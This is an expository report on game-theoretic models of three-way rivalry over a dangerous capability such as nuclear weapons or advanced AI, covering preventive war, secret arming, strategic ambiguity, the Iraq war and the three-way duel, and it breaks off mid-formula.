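# Uncertainty about rivals' intentions in a three-way contest for a dangerous technology

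## Three rivals, one dangerous capability, and what each does not know

States have often competed for a technology that would give its owner a large advantage over everyone else. Nuclear weapons are the best documented example, and very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. In this report, such a technology is the capability, and the rival deciding whether to obtain it is the acquirer. The acquirer can build openly, build in secret, race, hold back, or attack a competitor first. Which option is wise depends on how the other rivals respond, but the acquirer has to choose before it knows how they will respond.

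Guessing a rival's intentions is much harder when there are two rivals instead of one. Suppose state A could have the capability in three years. B might start its own programme, bomb A's, or accept the result. C might help B, help A, or stay out and let them weaken each other. B's choice may also depend on what it expects C to do. Most formal models of such contests have two players, so they cover only part of this problem.

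### Three unknowns

A does not know for certain what weapons and laboratories B and C have, or how close each is to the capability. It also does not know what they want, what they would do if A went ahead, or what they tell each other about A.

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 partly because of ignorance about their relative strength. According to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. These chances add up to well over 100 percent, so the two estimates cannot both be right. The Russian government refused to make real concessions because it trusted its own estimate.

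A rival's intentions are harder to establish than its strength. On 30 August 1969 the CIA asked six of its senior analysts how likely the Soviet Union was to attack China during September. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that their estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.85.

One rival can learn about another from what the third says. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Beijing came to take Soviet nuclear threats seriously that same summer, and on 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, spoke to the press about Moscow's conduct. China could therefore learn about the Soviet Union from an American official's remarks to reporters. Britain was in a similar position in 1904. As Japan's recent ally, it understood the Japanese army better than other European powers did, and Russia would have benefited from hearing what it knew.

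The first two unknowns already figure in the debate on AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race for AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and thresholds for action. With three rivals, each is also unsure of what passes between the other two.

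### Beliefs, bluffs and evidence

Game theorists speak of incomplete information when a player does not know another's aims, strength or payoffs and has to act on probabilities. A simple model of Fearon's shows how this can lead to war. A demands a share of a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. Suppose A would win a war half the time and the war would cost A 0.1. B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, and only B knows it. A can demand 0.5 and be certain of peace. Demanding 0.65 gives A more on average, about 0.56, but B then fights 37.5 per cent of the time. If A knew B's cost, it would demand the most B would accept, and there would be no war.

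Asking B how much a war would hurt it would not help A, because B would say "very little" whatever the truth, to get a better offer. Fearon proves that in this game B's announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, so long as A does not randomise its demand. Sometimes a state also hides the truth because its rival could use it. Japan, for example, could hardly have convinced the Russians of its strength by explaining how it planned to win, since that would have helped them prepare.

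Evidence that B cannot easily fake is worth more than B's word, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. A begins with a prior belief, say about whether B will attack. It then observes something and asks how probable that observation would be if B were going to attack, and how probable if B were not. The ratio of the two multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if attack) ÷ P(evidence if no attack)

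A CIA article on Bayesian updating describes a case in which foreign troops have moved to a border, and an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Applied to the estimates of August 1969, that ratio doubles each analyst's odds. An analyst at 0.20 goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 4, a probability of one third. The analyst at 0.85 goes from 17 to 3 to 34 to 3, or about 0.92. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree. If B knows which signs A is watching, B can also stage or suppress them, which pushes the ratio towards 1, the point at which the signs no longer change A's estimate.

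Fisk describes an experiment that applied Bayes' rule every week that September. Each analyst named the events that had influenced him, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reserves, and estimated both probabilities for each event. The result became the next week's prior. No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the calculated figure had stayed below their intuitive estimate. This is weak evidence for the rule, because any method that produced lower numbers would have looked better after the attack failed to happen. Fisk also words the hypothesis in several ways (a strike on China's nuclear facilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack), so the analysts may not all have been estimating the same thing.

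Two analysts' disagreement over one event is more instructive than the experiment's result. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing that month. One analyst treated the visit as irrelevant, and another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Bayes' rule cannot settle this disagreement, because each analyst's likelihood ratio comes from their own theory of how Soviet leaders behave.

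### Knowing that the others know

Rivals also hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but may each think that she alone knows. Once one student says it aloud, everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Philosophers call the first situation mutual knowledge and the second common knowledge.

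If A is acquiring the capability in secret, it may be harmed less by B and C each discovering its programme privately than by one public accusation. While each believes that it alone has discovered the programme, neither can count on the other's help, and either may prefer to keep quiet and protect its sources. If A then tests the capability openly, or B denounces the programme before the United Nations, B and C learn nothing new about A, but they learn that they can plan together. Neither can keep pretending to its own public or its allies that it has seen nothing.

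### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Even if B could see A's programme and knew A's aims perfectly, it might still attack. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that B attacks now to stop A from becoming stronger later. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and wants to go first. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, counts missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means of preventive attack.

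Fearon explains the motive as a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but one of them will later have reason to break it. In a numerical example, A and B divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A would win a war today with probability 0.4, but from next year, once it has the capability, that probability would be 0.7. Fighting would reduce B's total payoff by 2.

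If the two split evenly for ever, each would have 5. By fighting today B can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2, which is 4, and A can expect 4 less its own costs. So both prefer the even split. But next year A will be able to demand 0.9 of the annual prize, and B, now weaker, will give way. Even if A hands over everything this year as a goodwill gesture, peace is worth only 1.9 to B. B attacks. In general, with *p₁* and *p₂* for A's chances before and after, *c* for B's cost of war and *δ* for the weight of next year's share, preventive war follows when

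*δp₂* − *p₁* > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

that is, roughly, when A's rise is large compared with what a war would cost B.

Nobody in this example is mistaken about anything, so better intelligence would not prevent the war. B fears the peace terms that a stronger A will set, though it does not expect A to invade later. A would gladly promise moderation, since the war would hurt A too, but no court can enforce the promise. A smaller rise in A's power would be a remedy. Fearon points out that a growing state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds a common mechanism behind preventive war and preemptive attacks.

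Fearon doubts that the commitment problem caused war by itself in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growth, which made them more willing to take a serious risk, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Ignorance and the commitment problem combined in that case, and they would probably do so in a contest over a new technology, where B must also estimate how much the capability will add to A's power. Opinions differ widely on how much AI would add. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's causes to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans) and puts more weight on the commitment problem. Fearon is less alarmed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not enable a state to conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, which would make the shift in power much smaller than many people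 fear.

The same arithmetic gives A a reason to hide its rise. If B would attack while A is rising, A wants to finish rising before B notices. That would be a fait accompli, a change that rivals discover too late to prevent. (Fearon uses the term more loosely, for a move that B can still answer with war.) Secrecy is also dangerous, because B may attack a programme it only suspects.

### What a third rival adds

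The German sociologist Simmel observed in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902) that a pair has no majority and that adding a third member makes a majority possible. Among three armed rivals, any two can form a coalition against the third, although the weaker partner has reason to fear that it will be the next target.

The rival left out can mediate between the other two, or it can profit from their quarrel as what Simmel called the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. It can also provoke the quarrel to divide and rule, which is the most active of the roles that *The social Theory of Georg Simmel* describes. An acquirer may welcome a fight between B and C because it gives the acquirer more time. By the same reasoning, it should hesitate before fighting B, since C might be the only winner.

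Adding a third player can even remove the bargain that always exists between two. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, models three states that dispute a single policy with full information and enforceable agreements, so both of Fearon's causes are absent. Suppose the policy lies on a line from 0 to 1, the states want 0, 0.5 and 1, they are equally strong, and war costs each of them 0.05. If the state at 0 fights the one in the middle, the policy is equally likely to end at 0 or 0.5. That averages 0.25, and the cost of war brings it to 0.30, so the state at 0 will accept no settlement above 0.30. By the same reasoning, the state at 1 will accept none below 0.70, so no settlement satisfies both. In the full game, an attacker must also consider that the excluded state could join in, which may be enough to keep the peace, but Gallop shows that war remains a possible equilibrium.

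The result holds for disputes over a policy that affects everyone. When three states are dividing a good, Gallop finds that a peaceful division always exists. A dangerous capability looks more like a policy dispute, and Iran's nuclear programme is one of his examples. He also reports that militarised disputes between two states become wars about 2 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 10 per cent for disputes among three states and 15 per cent for all disputes among more than two. Those rates are consistent with the theory but do not prove it, because serious disputes probably draw in more states.

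*Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on each side. Private information on just one front can cause war on both. The second enemy may join while the central state is fighting the first, or the central state may attack one enemy early to strengthen its position against the other.

Finally, a third rival adds another channel for secrets. If there are only two players, B learns about A from A's behaviour or from B's own spies. A third player, C, can pass on what it knows, withhold it or distort it, so before confiding in C, A has to consider whether B will find out. Bayes' rule applies to C's reports as it does to troop movements. If C wants A and B to go to war, it will warn B about A whether or not the warning is true, so the warning should hardly change B's mind.

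### The triads

The nuclear evidence comes mainly from three triads: the United States, the Soviet Union and China; South Africa and the two superpowers; and Iraq, Iran and the United States.

In AI, the United States and China are the two obvious rivals, but the choice of a third is debatable. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a bipolar field. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three, and by May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, against China's 15. Middle powers such as the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, from chips to energy. They could count as a third rival only as a group, and they would first have to agree among themselves. The leading AI companies are another candidate. Segal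 considers their reach comparable in some respects to that of countries, and they understand their systems better than the governments that regulate them, though each also operates under some government's laws. Russia is a candidate because of its nuclear arsenal. Litwak, in *Tripolar Instability*, places it with the United States and China in a three-way nuclear order that he regards as less stable than the old two-way balance, and a state with such an arsenal can influence a contest over AI without leading in the technology.

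## Acquiring in secret and being attacked on suspicion

In Fearon's example of preventive war, A becomes stronger next year whatever anyone does, and better intelligence would not keep the peace. A weapons programme is different because A has to decide to start one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this decision with two players, A, which may seek the weapon, and B, which watches A and would lose if A succeeded. In this model, better intelligence can keep the peace, because war is possible only when B cannot see for certain whether A is secretly arming. The model leaves out the third rival.

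### The decision to arm

A first decides whether to start a programme, at a cost of *k*. B cannot observe this decision directly. If A has started, B receives a warning with probability *p*, and there are no false alarms. B then either attacks, which stops any programme, or makes A a peaceful offer. If B does not attack, a programme that A has started succeeds, and in the next period A can demand more because it would do better in a war.

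Let *E* be what A's success would transfer from B to A, and *C* what B gives up by fighting instead of bargaining. Debs and Monteiro prove that there are four cases:

- *E* ≤ *k*. The programme is not worth its cost, so A does not arm and there is peace.
- *k* < *E* ≤ *C*. A arms and B tolerates it, because a war would cost B more than A's success.
- *E* is greater than both *k* and *C*, but (1 − *p*)*E* ≤ *k*. B would attack after a warning, and A's chance of escaping detection is too small to justify the cost. A does not arm, and there is peace.
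- *E* is greater than both *k* and *C*, and (1 − *p*)*E* > *k*. War occurs with some probability.

With perfect detection, *p* is 1, so (1 − *p*)*E* is zero and the case that leads to war cannot arise. Either war would be too damaging for B, so B tolerates a stronger A, or B's threat to attack is credible and A never starts because it knows B would notice at once.

Poor detection makes a fait accompli tempting. If B attacked only after a warning, A could expect to gain (1 − *p*)*E* from a secret programme, which is more than the programme costs, so A would arm. B can work this out, so it cannot treat the absence of a warning as proof that A has no programme. But B cannot attack every time it sees nothing. If it did, A would never pay for a programme that B was going to destroy, and B would be fighting costly wars for no reason. In equilibrium both sides are therefore unpredictable. A arms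 some of the time, B sometimes attacks without evidence, and some of those attacks fall on an A that has no programme.

As in Fearon's bargaining game, A's statements are not credible, and A cannot commit not to arm in secret. War in Debs and Monteiro's model therefore requires both of Fearon's causes, incomplete information and a commitment problem.

### When suspicion is enough

Suppose B would lose 20 from a war and 60 from A's success. If B attacks, it loses 20 for certain. If it waits, its expected loss is 60 times the probability that A is arming. Attacking has the smaller expected loss when that probability is above 20/60, or one third. In general, the threshold is *C*/*E*, where *C* is B's loss from a war and *E* is its loss from A's success.

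B begins with a 40 per cent belief that A is arming, then sees no sign of a programme. If B would have detected one half the time, Bayes' rule halves the odds that A is arming, from 2:3 to 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 15, so B waits. If B would have detected a programme only 20 per cent of the time, seeing no sign is much weaker evidence that A is not arming. The odds fall only to 8:15, a probability of about 35 per cent, and the expected loss from waiting is almost 21, so B attacks even though it has found no evidence against A.

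A may have behaved in exactly the same way in both cases. What differs is the quality of B's intelligence, and with these numbers B's decision changes when its chance of detection falls below 25 per cent. (Two watchers who compared notes would miss less, if each believed the other.)

The starting belief of 40 per cent was an assumption. In the full model A chooses how often to arm in the light of what B will do, and B's belief has to match that choice. If a programme costs A 12, Debs and Monteiro's formulas give these results:

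| B's chance of detecting a programme | How often A arms | How often B attacks after seeing nothing | Risk of war | Share of wars in which A was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 75% | 77% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | never | never | 0% | none |

A arms less often when B's intelligence is worse, because B attacks more readily. War is still more likely, and more of the wars are mistakes. With these numbers, B needs an 80 per cent chance of detection to deter A. The risk of war is about 57 per cent just below that level and zero just above it. Better intelligence may therefore achieve little until it makes secret arming unprofitable. The risks are so high partly because B can only attack or bargain, whereas real states can also impose sanctions, demand inspections or sabotage a laboratory.

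In a longer version of the game, a preventive war stops A from arming for a fixed number of periods. The longer a war prevents arming, the less suspicion B needs before it attacks, and A arms less often in response. More effective wars are therefore more likely to hit states that are not arming. B could instead pay A to stay unarmed, but this may fail however patient the two sides are, because B can avoid the payments by attacking.

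### Waiting for the last stage

In Debs and Monteiro's game, B doesn't know whether A has a programme at all. Often, though, a rival knows that a programme exists but not how far it has got. Bas and Coe (2016) model this situation in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their model, unless the two sides make a deal, B watches the programme and attacks only when success seems imminent.

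The programme has two stages, and A's progress through them depends on luck as well as effort. From time to time B learns which stage A has reached. In the case Bas and Coe focus on, B attacks at once if it finds A in the last stage. If it finds A still in the first, B is reassured for the moment, and its estimate of the probability that A has reached the last stage resets to zero. While B learns nothing, that estimate rises, because A keeps working.

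Suppose A has a 20 per cent chance each year of reaching the last stage and, from the year it arrives, a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a weapon. By their formula, B's estimate of the chance that A is in the last stage is about 18 per cent after one year without news, 43 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five. If B attacks once its estimate reaches 50 per cent, it attacks after the fourth year, although it has received no new information.

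In the earlier example, silence counted in A's favour because a programme might have set off a warning. Here B already assumes that A has a programme, so as time passes in silence, B thinks it more likely that A has reached the last stage. That estimate does not always keep rising. If A has a 10 per cent chance each year of reaching the last stage and a 30 per cent chance of finishing once there, the estimate levels off near 26 per cent, because an A that had got so far would probably have finished by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would learn of a finished weapon. If B's threshold for attacking is higher than that, it never attacks on silence alone.

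Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers. Israel's treatment of Iraq seems to be an example. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on Iraqi records captured in 2003, Israel first detected Iraq's nuclear intentions in 1974. It tried sabotage and the murder of scientists, and did not bomb the Osirak reactor complex until June 1981.

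The bombing also made Iraq harder to watch. Saddam Hussein decided to spend more on the programme and to bury future installations, and he told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Israel did not hear of the secret uranium enrichment until 1989, and the extent of it surprised the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. Two historians of the programme think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. A state that uses force to delay a rival's programme may therefore get less warning of the next attempt.

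Bas and Coe also find that policies meant to delay a programme or improve monitoring can encourage proliferation. Their work on negotiated deals suggests one way this could happen. They conclude that a deal is possible only if the alternative is costly conflict. A watcher that feels less urgency may be unwilling to attack or to pay A to stop, so A can carry on. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so if A expects one, it will refuse the early offer.

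### Iraq between the United States and Iran

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or long-range missiles, and made the lifting of sanctions conditional on its cooperation with inspectors. Saddam ordered the destruction of the banned weapons in 1991. His officials did much of this in secret and also destroyed records that could have confirmed it. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had left Iraq unable to prove its compliance. By 2002 Iraq had no active weapons programme, but it could not demonstrate this to the United States.

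Debs and Monteiro (2013) use their model to explain the invasion in *What Caused the Iraq War?*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the Bush administration less confident that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, which corresponds to a lower *p*. The administration also feared that Iraq might pass a nuclear weapon to terrorists, which raised *E*, and it expected an easy victory, which kept *C* low. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but in a war it could have inflicted heavy damage on the United States and its allies. Even before North Korea had a weapon, Washington had few good options against it, so a weapon would have changed less. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, after nearly four years away, and their findings were ambiguous. The administration demanded conclusive evidence of disarmament and invaded in March 2003 when it did not get it.

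Saddam could have tried harder to remove the doubt. A common explanation for why he did not is that he feared Iran, which had fought a long war with Iraq in the 1980s and might have taken advantage of a weak neighbour. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons and questioned captured officials after the invasion, concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home unsure. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but refused a suggestion to dispel all doubt because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. An Iraqi Republican Guard commander, General Hamdani, called the policy "deterrence by doubt".

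*Sanctions with Inspectors* disputes this explanation. Saddam recorded many meetings with his advisers, and the study finds no new evidence in the captured records that he kept up the doubt to deter Iran, Israel or a revolt at home. It finds instead that Iraqi leaders feared being punished for what they disclosed. They expected each new admission to anger the United States and embarrass the governments defending Iraq at the UN, so they mostly admitted what the inspectors could already show. In 1991, for example, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who directed much of the weapons work, told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration to include only activities that were already known.

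Kamil's defection to Jordan in August 1995 allows a partial test of whether Saddam mainly wanted to keep Iran guessing. If he did, he had reason to deny as much as possible of what Kamil might say. Instead his officials listed every programme that Kamil knew about and disclosed them all. They put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged that this was a real attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, though, the inspectors learned that Iraq had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which they had not suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was an expert deceiver.

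This is good evidence about 1995 but weaker evidence about 2002. Saddam did not make the recordings for American listeners, whereas officials questioned after the war had reason to present the policy as a clever plan. But even if Saddam kept silent out of fear in the early 1990s, he could have come to value the doubt later. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another historian of the programme, adds that Iraqi officials were often afraid to disclose things even when they had permission, because Saddam was unpredictable. Some of what outsiders took for deliberate ambiguity may therefore have been bad administration.

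### When doubt deters and when it fails

Baliga and Sjöström show that ambiguity can be a sensible policy. In their model, A is a small power that can refuse inspections, and B is a big power that must decide whether to attack. A does not know whether B is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove never wants to attack, a hawk attacks whether or not it thinks A is armed, and an opportunist would attack only if A were unarmed. B is also unsure about A, which is probably a normal state but may be a "crazy" one that would share its weapons with terrorists.

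Inspections in this model are cheap and never wrong, but they can encourage A to arm. An opportunist will attack A if it learns that A is unarmed, so when inspections always reveal the truth, A always tries to arm in equilibrium. If A can refuse inspections, an opportunist cannot tell whether A could hurt it, and may leave A alone. This gives A some of the protection of a weapon without the expense, so it arms less often. If A does have weapons, it also keeps quiet about them, because B would take an open display as a sign that A is a crazy state.

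Suppose B's benefit from attacking an unarmed A is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10, and A's weapons cost an attacker 10. Leaving an armed A alone costs B 2 if A is normal and 12 if A is crazy, and there is a one in ten chance that A is crazy. An attack costs A 100, of which weapons would save 80. A weapons programme costs A 18.4 and works half the time. Under full disclosure A always tries to arm, so the chance that B faces an armed A is 50 per cent, and the risk of an attack is 32.5 per cent. Under full ambiguity a normal A tries only a quarter of the time, and the chance that B faces an armed A falls to about 16 per cent. But the risk of an attack rises to 46 per cent, because most opportunists now attack despite the risk that A is armed. Every type of B does better under ambiguity, and a normal A does slightly worse.

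The result depends on the cost of the programme. If arming is so expensive that A would not try even under inspection, B gains nothing from ambiguity. If it is cheap enough, A will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather have inspections. B's demands may then reveal something about its type. An opportunist insists on inspections, while doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, since neither would use what inspectors found and both prefer an unarmed A. This fails if A thinks the conciliatory message is too likely to come from a hawk.

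Uncertainty can preserve peace in other models too. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), a state can pay to learn its own strength in secret before it receives a final offer. War is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, because the state making the offer then does not know whether the other has learned its strength, and may offer terms that only a state that knows it is weak would accept. More uncertainty can make peace more likely, but only if it is mostly about what a war would cost the state receiving the offer. More uncertainty about who would win makes war more likely. A new weapon changes who would win, so the peaceful effect of uncertainty probably matters less in the contests discussed here.

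Baliga and Sjöström's model has only one big power, and they leave the case of several for later work. But at least two countries, Iran and the United States, were judging whether Iraq had weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran leaves Iraq alone as long as it puts the chance of hidden weapons above 20 per cent, and that the United States attacks if it puts the chance above one third. If both rely on the same public evidence, any belief between those figures deters Iran without provoking an American attack. Now suppose the United States begins to fear that Iraq will give weapons to terrorists, and raises its estimate of the loss if Iraq is armed from 60 to 200, while the loss from war stays at 20. Its threshold for attacking drops to 10 per cent, so any belief high enough to deter Iran also leads to an American attack.

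Debs and Monteiro connect the invasion with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty. For a 1 percent chance to justify war, the catastrophe would have to cost at least a hundred times as much as the war. They write that the administration expected a war to cost orders of magnitude less than deterring a nuclear-armed Saddam. A state facing an opponent that reasons this way can leave almost no doubt about whether it is seeking the weapon without risking attack.

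Saddam might have escaped this dilemma by sending different messages to the United States and Iran, but he would have needed proof that the United States could check and would keep secret. A private assurance would have proved nothing. Inspections could have provided proof, but the inspectors reported to the Security Council, so Iran would have learned the result too.

Israel's ambiguity about its nuclear weapons has lasted much longer. It works as long as Israel's neighbours believe that the weapons probably exist, even if the United States believes this too. Unlike Iraq's audiences, they can all share this belief without any of them having a reason to attack. Israel also avoids the sanctions or arms race that an open declaration could bring.

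### Other explanations of the war

The political scientist David Lake objects that uncertainty was not the problem in 2002. Nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons. They were wrong, and the model does not explain why. Lake looks for the answer in psychology. He also thinks that Saddam's attempt to deter both Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority was central to the failure, because otherwise it is hard to explain why Saddam did not give way when an invasion was almost certain.

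Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out and were not confident they would detect a later attempt in time. Debs and Monteiro accept that misperception and multiple audiences played a part, but deny that either was necessary for the war to happen.

Lake is right that the model has no place for a serious error of judgement, because in equilibrium B's beliefs are correct on average. When B sees nothing and puts the chance of a secret programme at one third, a third of the states in A's position really are arming, and a war against an innocent one is bad luck. If B instead started by mistakenly putting the chance at 90 per cent, and inspectors with an even chance of finding a programme found nothing, its belief would fall only to about 82 per cent. The inspectors would need a detection rate above 94 per cent for the same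 result to bring B's belief below one third. If the administration was as confident as Lake says, ordinary improvements in inspection would not have prevented the war, and an explanation of the war has to account for that confidence.

Lake also doubts the administration's estimate of *C*, which counted the cost of removing Saddam but ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. In the example, a watcher that puts the cost of war at 20 will attack if its belief is above one third. If the true cost is 60, it should not attack even when it is certain. A writer in Washington Monthly adds that occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the start, and that a theory of preventive strikes does not obviously explain an occupation.

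In Debs and Monteiro's account, nobody could believe Saddam's promise not to arm. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds the commitment problem on the American side, because Iraq had no assurance that disarming would end its punishment. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam from power. In Debs and Monteiro's model, B leaves A alone once it is sure that A is unarmed, so A benefits from being visible to B. Saddam did not expect that benefit. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 his government stopped cooperating with the inspectors.

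## How the third rival may react

In the examples so far, B knew how much it would lose in a war with A. With a third rival in the contest, much of that loss depends on what C does. C can join B's attack, protect A, stand aside, or let the two fight and take advantage of their weakness afterwards.

In the earlier example, B would lose 60 if A succeeded and 20 in a war that C stayed out of, so B attacks when it puts the chance that A is arming above one third. Suppose B's loss from war would instead be 10 if C helped B, which lowers the threshold to 17 per cent, 35 if C exploited the fight, which raises it to 58 per cent, and 50 if C defended A, which raises it to 83 per cent. If B thinks all four reactions are equally likely, it expects to lose about 29 in a war and attacks above 48 per cent. So if B puts the chance that A is arming at 40 per cent, it attacks if it is sure that C will stand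 aside, but not if it has no idea what C will do.

B can ask C how it would react. But asking reveals what B is considering, C may tell A about the question, and C is not bound by its answer. The United States asked the Soviet Union such a question about China's nuclear programme in 1963 and tried again in 1964. In 1969 a Soviet official asked the United States a similar question.

### A challenger that waits for the other

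In *Tri-polar Deterrence*, the game theorist Frank Zagare considers a state that defends the status quo against two challengers. If the challengers pursue separate disputes, he argues, two-player theory is enough, because whatever deters the more dangerous one will also deter the other. If they act together in a tacit alliance, the defender in effect faces a single opponent, and Cold War deterrence theory still applies. He sees a need for new theory only when the second challenger stays out unless the first upsets the status quo.

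Suppose the defender would lose 30 by giving way to the first challenger and 20 by fighting it. It would fight, so a challenger that knows this does not challenge it. Now add a second challenger, which might seize something the defender values at 40 while it is fighting the first. The defender still fights if it puts the chance of this below one in four, but above that it gives way. The first challenger therefore has to guess how likely the defender thinks a seizure is, even if the two challengers have never spoken, and an analysis of any one pair of the three would miss this.

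Zagare and Marc Kilgour built a theory in which every player is always rational, and Zagare extends it to this situation. He objects that older deterrence theory treats states as rational when they are being deterred but irrational when they are deterring others. By his standard, C's promise to protect A should restrain B only if C would still want to keep that promise after B attacked.

His claim that two-player theory can handle separate disputes holds only if the disputes are unlikely to break out together. That is doubtful if the defender has to use the same forces in both, because sending the fleet to one dispute makes the other more tempting to start. The second challenger then waits for the first to act.

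### Friends and enemies in a triangle

The political scientist Lowell Dittmer classified triangles in 1981 by the relations within them. If each of the three pairs is either friendly or hostile, there can be no friendly pairs, one, two or three. Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, gives Dittmer's names for the four types:

| Friendly pairs | Dittmer's name | Relations |
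|---|---|---|
| None | Unit veto | All three are hostile to one another |
| One | Stable marriage | Two cooperate against the third |
| Two | Romantic triangle | One is on good terms with two that are hostile to each other |
| Three | Ménage à trois | All three cooperate |

In a stable marriage, where two rivals are partners against the third, a partner that attacks the outsider can hope the other partner will help or at least stand aside. In a unit veto, where all three are hostile to one another, an attacker has to expect the third rival to exploit the fight. In a romantic triangle, where one rival is on good terms with two that are hostile to each other, both hostile rivals have reason to seek the support of the first.

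Luchina, who works at a Russian research institute, describes Russia and China as a stable marriage facing the United States, and expects this to last as long as their disputes with Washington do. But even a friendly pair has reason to be cautious. More than a decade ago, Russian experts acknowledged that the two countries might be silently deterring each other, since either could quickly retarget its missiles at the other. Luchina considers this question hypothetical now that relations have improved.

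The classification assumes that everyone knows which pairs are friendly. In June 1969 the State Department's China and Soviet specialists agreed that Moscow and Beijing each suspected Washington of colluding with the other, according to declassified records collected in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). Each government feared being the odd one out in a stable marriage, and at least one of them had to be wrong.

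### The three-way duel

Kilgour has also studied the three-way duel, or "truel", a much simpler model of conflict. Shooter A hits one time in three, B two times in three and C every time. They fire in that order until only one is left. Each knows how well the others shoot and cares only about being the last survivor.

Suppose A begins by missing on purpose. B must then shoot at C, because C would otherwise kill B, the more dangerous of its two opponents. If B hits, A has the first shot in a duel with B. A wins that duel at once with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/9 both miss and it starts again, so A's chance is (1/3) ÷ (1 − 2/9), or 3/7. If B misses C, C kills B, and A has a single shot at C. A's chance of surviving is therefore

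2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.

If A fires at C instead and hits, B has the first shot in their duel and A's chance drops to 1/7. If A misses, it is where it would have been by holding fire. That gives

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31 per cent.

Firing at B is worse still, because a hit leaves A facing C, who never misses. When A holds fire, B survives 38 per cent of the time and C only 22 per cent, although C is the best shot.

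This works only if B is accurate enough to threaten C. If A hit one shot in five and B three in ten, A would do slightly better by firing at C straight away.

An acquirer is in the position of a duellist who can improve its aim. With B and C unchanged, A's prospects are as follows:

| A's chance of hitting | A's best first move | A's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Hold fire | 40% |
| 3/5 | Hold fire | 66% |
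| 3/4 | Fire at C | 20% |
| 1 | Fire at C | 33% |

A benefits from practice until it becomes a better shot than B. From then on, C wants to kill A first, and B can hold its fire and let C do so. Even if A never misses, it is worse off than it was as the worst shot of the three. The danger comes from what the others believe about A's strength. If A secretly improved to hitting three times in four while the others still believed it hit one time in three, its chance of surviving would be about 80 per cent.

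### A suspected pact

Now suppose B and C may have agreed to shoot A first. If they have, holding fire gives A no chance at all, because C will kill it if B misses. Firing at C gives A a 1/3 chance of a hit and then a 1/7 chance against B, which is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If *q* is the probability of a pact, A should hold fire as long as

(1 − *q*) × 25/63 > (1 − *q*) × 59/189 + *q* × 1/21

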